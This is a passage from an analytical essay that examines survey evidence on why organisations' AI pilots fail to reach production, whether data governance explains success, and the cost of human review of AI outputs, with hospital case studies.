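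NANDA develops technical standards for networks of AI agents. According to a second article in Fortune (2025), NANDA might therefore benefit from the conclusion that existing AI tools don't work, although there is no indication that it skewed its results.

### Gartner's forecasts and the 59% figure

Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives, predicted that organisations would abandon 60% of AI projects "unsupported by AI-ready data" through 2026. The 60% applies only to projects without such data, not to all AI projects. Gartner's *Lack of AI-Ready Data Puts AI Projects at Risk* (2025) presents the forecast alongside a survey of 1,203 data managers, 63% of whom said that their organisations lacked the right data practices for AI or that they weren't sure. The survey didn't measure how many projects organisations had abandoned.

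To test the forecast, someone would have to record which projects had suitable data at the start, then compare the share of each group abandoned by the end of 2026. This comparison is needed because the forecast gives no abandonment rate for projects with suitable data. If organisations abandon 50% of those too, suitable data would save only one project in ten.

Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail*, an undated page, reports that at least 50% of generative AI projects are abandoned after a proof of concept (an early test of whether an idea works). In July 2024, Gartner (2024) had predicted that at least 30% would be abandoned by the end of 2025. The 50% figure isn't outlandish, but the later page presents it as a finding without giving a sample or method. The page also repeats the forecast's four reasons word for word ("poor data quality, inadequate risk controls, escalating costs or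 unclear business value"), so the list may reflect what Gartner already believed in 2024.

A more recent figure is that 59% of AI pilots fail to reach production, "primarily because of organizational constraints". Alareqi (2026) attributes it to Gartner's 2026 survey of chief executives in *3 deliberate moves for businesses to maintain trust in AI decisions*, an article for Incorta, which sells data and analytics software. The survey covered 469 CEOs and other senior executives and ended in the last quarter of 2025, but Gartner's announcement of it (Gartner, 2026) doesn't include the 59% figure. It is therefore unclear what counted as a pilot or as production, and whether executives counted their own projects or guessed.

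Even if the figure is right, it only partly supports the case for data governance. "Organizational constraints" could mean that nobody is responsible for the data, or equally that the project had no budget or that staff didn't want the tool.

### Scaling, profit and pilots that should stop

Other surveys define success differently. Deloitte found that 25% of respondents had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production. CIO Dive cites an Infosys report from August 2026 in which nearly three-quarters of executives had successfully scaled fewer than a quarter of theirs. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 1,303 people, only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach, a measure that excludes a company with one excellent tool in one department.

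In a survey by McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). The share who said their organisation was scaling AI rose from 38% to 44% over the same period. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

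The other 63% aren't failed pilots. Respondents estimated the effect on profit themselves, and some who saw no company-wide effect still reported savings or extra revenue in particular departments. Because a ministry doesn't make a profit, the Department for Education's letter tool could save clerks time for years without affecting this measure.

Stopping a pilot can also be the right decision, since pilots are meant to test whether an idea works. The companies that Gartner calls high performers regularly review their AI projects and drop or cut back the weak ones. They reported positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives. Closing weak projects may account for part of that figure, because it raises the success rate even if no project improves. For example, a company with four profitable projects out of ten would go from 40% to 80% by closing five of the unprofitable ones.

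### What people blame when projects fail

Interviews and surveys about causes usually include data, but rarely put it far ahead of everything else. In 2024 James Ryseff and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, published interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. They identified five main causes of failure:

- leaders misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem that the AI was supposed to solve
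- the organisation lacked suitable data
- the team cared more about using the latest technology than about solving a real problem
- the organisation lacked the infrastructure to manage its data and put finished models into use
- the problem was too hard for AI

Data governance directly addresses the lack of suitable data and helps with part of the infrastructure. The interviews can't show how many failures each cause explains, and technical staff may be quicker than executives to blame leaders. The last cause has probably become less common since 2024 because models have improved.

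Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations, who reported that 28% of their AI uses fully succeeded and 20% failed outright. Gartner attributes the failures largely to overly ambitious or poorly scoped projects. Among the managers, 38% named poor or limited data as a direct cause of failure, and 38% of those who had faced setbacks named skills gaps.

Better data could rescue fewer than 38% of failed projects, because a project can have more than one fatal problem. Suppose that 40 of 100 pilots lack usable data, and that half of those 40 and half of the other 60 lack something else they need, such as a budget. Only 30 pilots reach production. If the company fixes the data for every pilot, 50 do. The fix rescues only 20 of the 40 pilots that lacked usable data, because the other 20 still lack something else.

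### What production needs that a pilot can do without

A pilot can succeed under conditions that won't last. The Department for Education's letter tool, for example, had only four of the roughly 400 briefing documents planned for it. One person can read four documents in an afternoon and correct any errors. With 400, the policy teams have to keep their own documents up to date, and someone has to notice when they don't.

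| What production needs | What a pilot may use instead | Does data governance supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Live, up-to-date data | An extract that someone cleaned by hand | Yes |
| Access rights for every user | A few trusted users who may see everything | Yes |
| A named owner | The project team | For the data, but not for the whole service |
| Monitoring | A person who checks every output | For changes in the data, but not for whether the tool helps |
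| A worthwhile use | Curiosity about the technology | No |
| Changed workflows | Extra effort by the project team | No |
| Acceptance by staff | Volunteers | No |
| A lasting budget | A one-off innovation fund | No |

Even perfect data won't make a tool worth paying for if staff rarely ask the questions it answers. According to Gartner's page on failed generative AI projects, the biggest reason they fail is a poorly chosen use combined with a lack of business value. Gartner also warns that a tiny cost per request can become unaffordable with thousands of users. In the McKinsey survey, about one in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

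Data governance requires someone to own, check and update each file, and the people who would do that work may resist it. In a Gartner survey of 223 data leaders, reported by the Russian publisher Открытые системы (2026), 60% blamed cultural resistance for failed governance efforts and 40% blamed a lack of funding. A company may therefore buy software to track its documents but have nobody willing to update the travel policy.

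A pilot would better predict how a tool will perform in production if it included some of the same difficulties. The letter office could connect the tool to the folders that policy teams actually maintain, give it to clerks who didn't volunteer, and record how long each reply takes, including checking. If the tool fails in this pilot, the office finds out before paying to load 400 documents.

### Why checking everything gets too expensive

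The person who checks every output in a pilot is often its main safeguard, and the hardest one to keep as volume grows. Suppose a check takes three minutes and a reviewer works eight hours a day without a break:

| | Outputs checked per day | Review time per day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with 200 outputs a day, all checked | 200 | 10 hours | 1.25 |
| Production with 20,000 outputs a day, all checked | 20,000 | 1,000 hours | 125 |
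| Production with 20,000 outputs a day, 5% checked | 1,000 | 50 hours | 6.25 |

The 125 reviewers might not even improve accuracy. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, 400 of the 20,000 outputs are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of those errors but introduce errors into 3% of the correct outputs, as in the earlier worked example, would leave 748 wrong.

Checking a random 5% is affordable but leaves 19,000 outputs unchecked every day. If 2% of them are wrong, 380 errors go out, compared with 38 if the error rate is 0.2%. The organisation therefore needs to know the error rate before it can decide whether to leave those outputs unchecked. A routing rule that sends the riskiest cases to reviewers could catch more errors with the same staff, but the organisation would still need a random sample to find out what the rule misses.

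Ordinary three-minute checks would also miss some of the errors in the sample. The same 50 hours would allow 300 careful ten-minute checks a day. After 20 working days, the organisation would have checked 6,000 outputs, enough to estimate a 2% error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

Many tools never handle such volumes. Checking the Department for Education's 800 letters a month would take 40 hours at three minutes each, or about a quarter of one clerk's time. The cost of full review could stop a bank from automating millions of decisions, but it would be a weak reason for a ministry to stop checking its letters.

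### Two hospital projects

MD Anderson Cancer Center, a public hospital in Texas, spent more than $62 million on a tool built with IBM's Watson to help doctors choose cancer treatments. When the University of Texas System's auditors reviewed the project in 2016, IBM had stopped supporting the tool and doctors weren't using it to treat patients. The hospital had piloted the tool with its old electronic records system, then switched to a new system without connecting the tool to it.

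Data governance should prevent this kind of problem. Someone responsible for the tool's data supply could have raised it when the hospital chose the new system. But the auditors mainly criticised how the hospital had bought and managed the project, and didn't assess how well the tool worked. Connecting the tool to the new records might have saved it, or might have added to the cost of a tool that doctors didn't need.

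Duke University Hospital in North Carolina did get an AI tool into routine use. Sepsis Watch, introduced in its emergency department in 2018, uses patients' live records to estimate their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Repairing Innovation* (2020), by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, found that the project depended heavily on nurses who watched the scores and phoned the emergency doctors about high-risk patients. The nurses had to work out when to call and how to present a computer's warning to busy doctors who might not welcome it.

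Sepsis Watch couldn't have run without live data, but the data alone wouldn't have changed anyone's treatment. The hospital also had to create a new job for the nurses and get the doctors to accept their calls, neither of which comes from data governance.

### Whether human judgement lets organisations scale AI

The example of Duke's nurses seems to support the claim that human oversight helps AI move into routine use. Wang makes the broader claim that organisations which scale AI with confidence have built "a disciplined practice of human judgement around every automated decision". The evidence is nearly a hundred conversations that Wang held over two years with people who deploy AI, for a forthcoming book that the article promotes. People at successful organisations may well describe their judgement as disciplined. To test whether that discipline explains their success, a researcher would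 also need to look for organisations that had it and failed to scale, and for others that scaled without it.

Wang's own examples don't involve a person approving each output. Payment networks take a fraction of a second to check whether a transaction is legitimate, and they couldn't operate if a person had to approve every card payment. Power grids balance supply and demand second by second. In both cases, people set the limits in advance, watch the system and change it when it goes wrong.

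The article also offers three questions for someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system: where should nobody use it; what data and assumptions is it built on; and what does it optimise for, and where did a particular output come from? Good records of data and its sources would help answer the last two. On this account, human judgement and data governance are hard to separate, because a manager can't judge whether to rely on a forecast without knowing which data went into it.

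The McKinsey survey gives some support to a narrower claim. It compares 92 "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant, with 1,429 other respondents. The high performers were more likely to say that their organisations had decided how and when a person needs to check outputs. Such a rule can help an organisation scale because it also identifies the outputs that nobody needs to check. But high performers also spent more and had more committed leaders, and nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others, so the survey can't show which of these differences mattered.

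Human approval may still help a project get started. A manager who would never let an untested tool write to the public might agree if a clerk reads every letter. The organisation can then use the pilot to gather the evidence it needs to check fewer letters later, but only if someone records the errors. In Gartner's survey of chief executives, 27% expected their organisations to operate mainly without human intervention by the end of 2028.

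### Separating data governance from good management

Organisations that do well with AI also tend to invest more in their data. Gartner (2026) surveyed 353 data and AI leaders and found that organisations reporting successful AI initiatives spent up to four times as much of their revenue on "foundational areas" as those with poor results. These areas included data quality, governance, staff skills and change management, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of governance. The fourfold difference is also a maximum. Success may have come before the higher spending, since a company whose AI projects make money has more reason to invest in the next one.

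An earlier survey has a similar problem. Gartner (2025) found that 45% of leaders in organisations with high "AI maturity" kept AI projects in production for at least three years, compared with 20% in low-maturity organisations. Gartner credits both robust governance and choosing projects for their business value and technical feasibility. An organisation that chooses its projects well would probably keep them running longer even if its data were only average.

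None of these surveys separates the effect of data governance from that of better management in general. A large company could do so with an experiment when it introduces the same AI assistant in, say, 40 departments. In 20 departments chosen at random, it would assign owners and expiry dates to documents and run regular quality checks. The other 20 would get the same amount of money and management attention for training and redesigning their work. After a year, the company would compare how many departments in each group still used the assistant routinely, what it cost them and how many of its answers were wrong.

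A comparison of forty departments could detect only a large difference in use. If 16 of the 20 departments with better data still used the assistant, compared with eight of the other 20, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but it could easily explain a result of 12 against 10. Error rates could be more informative because each department would produce thousands of answers. An independent audit of a few hundred from each might show that better data made the assistant more accurate, even if it didn't affect whether people kept using it.
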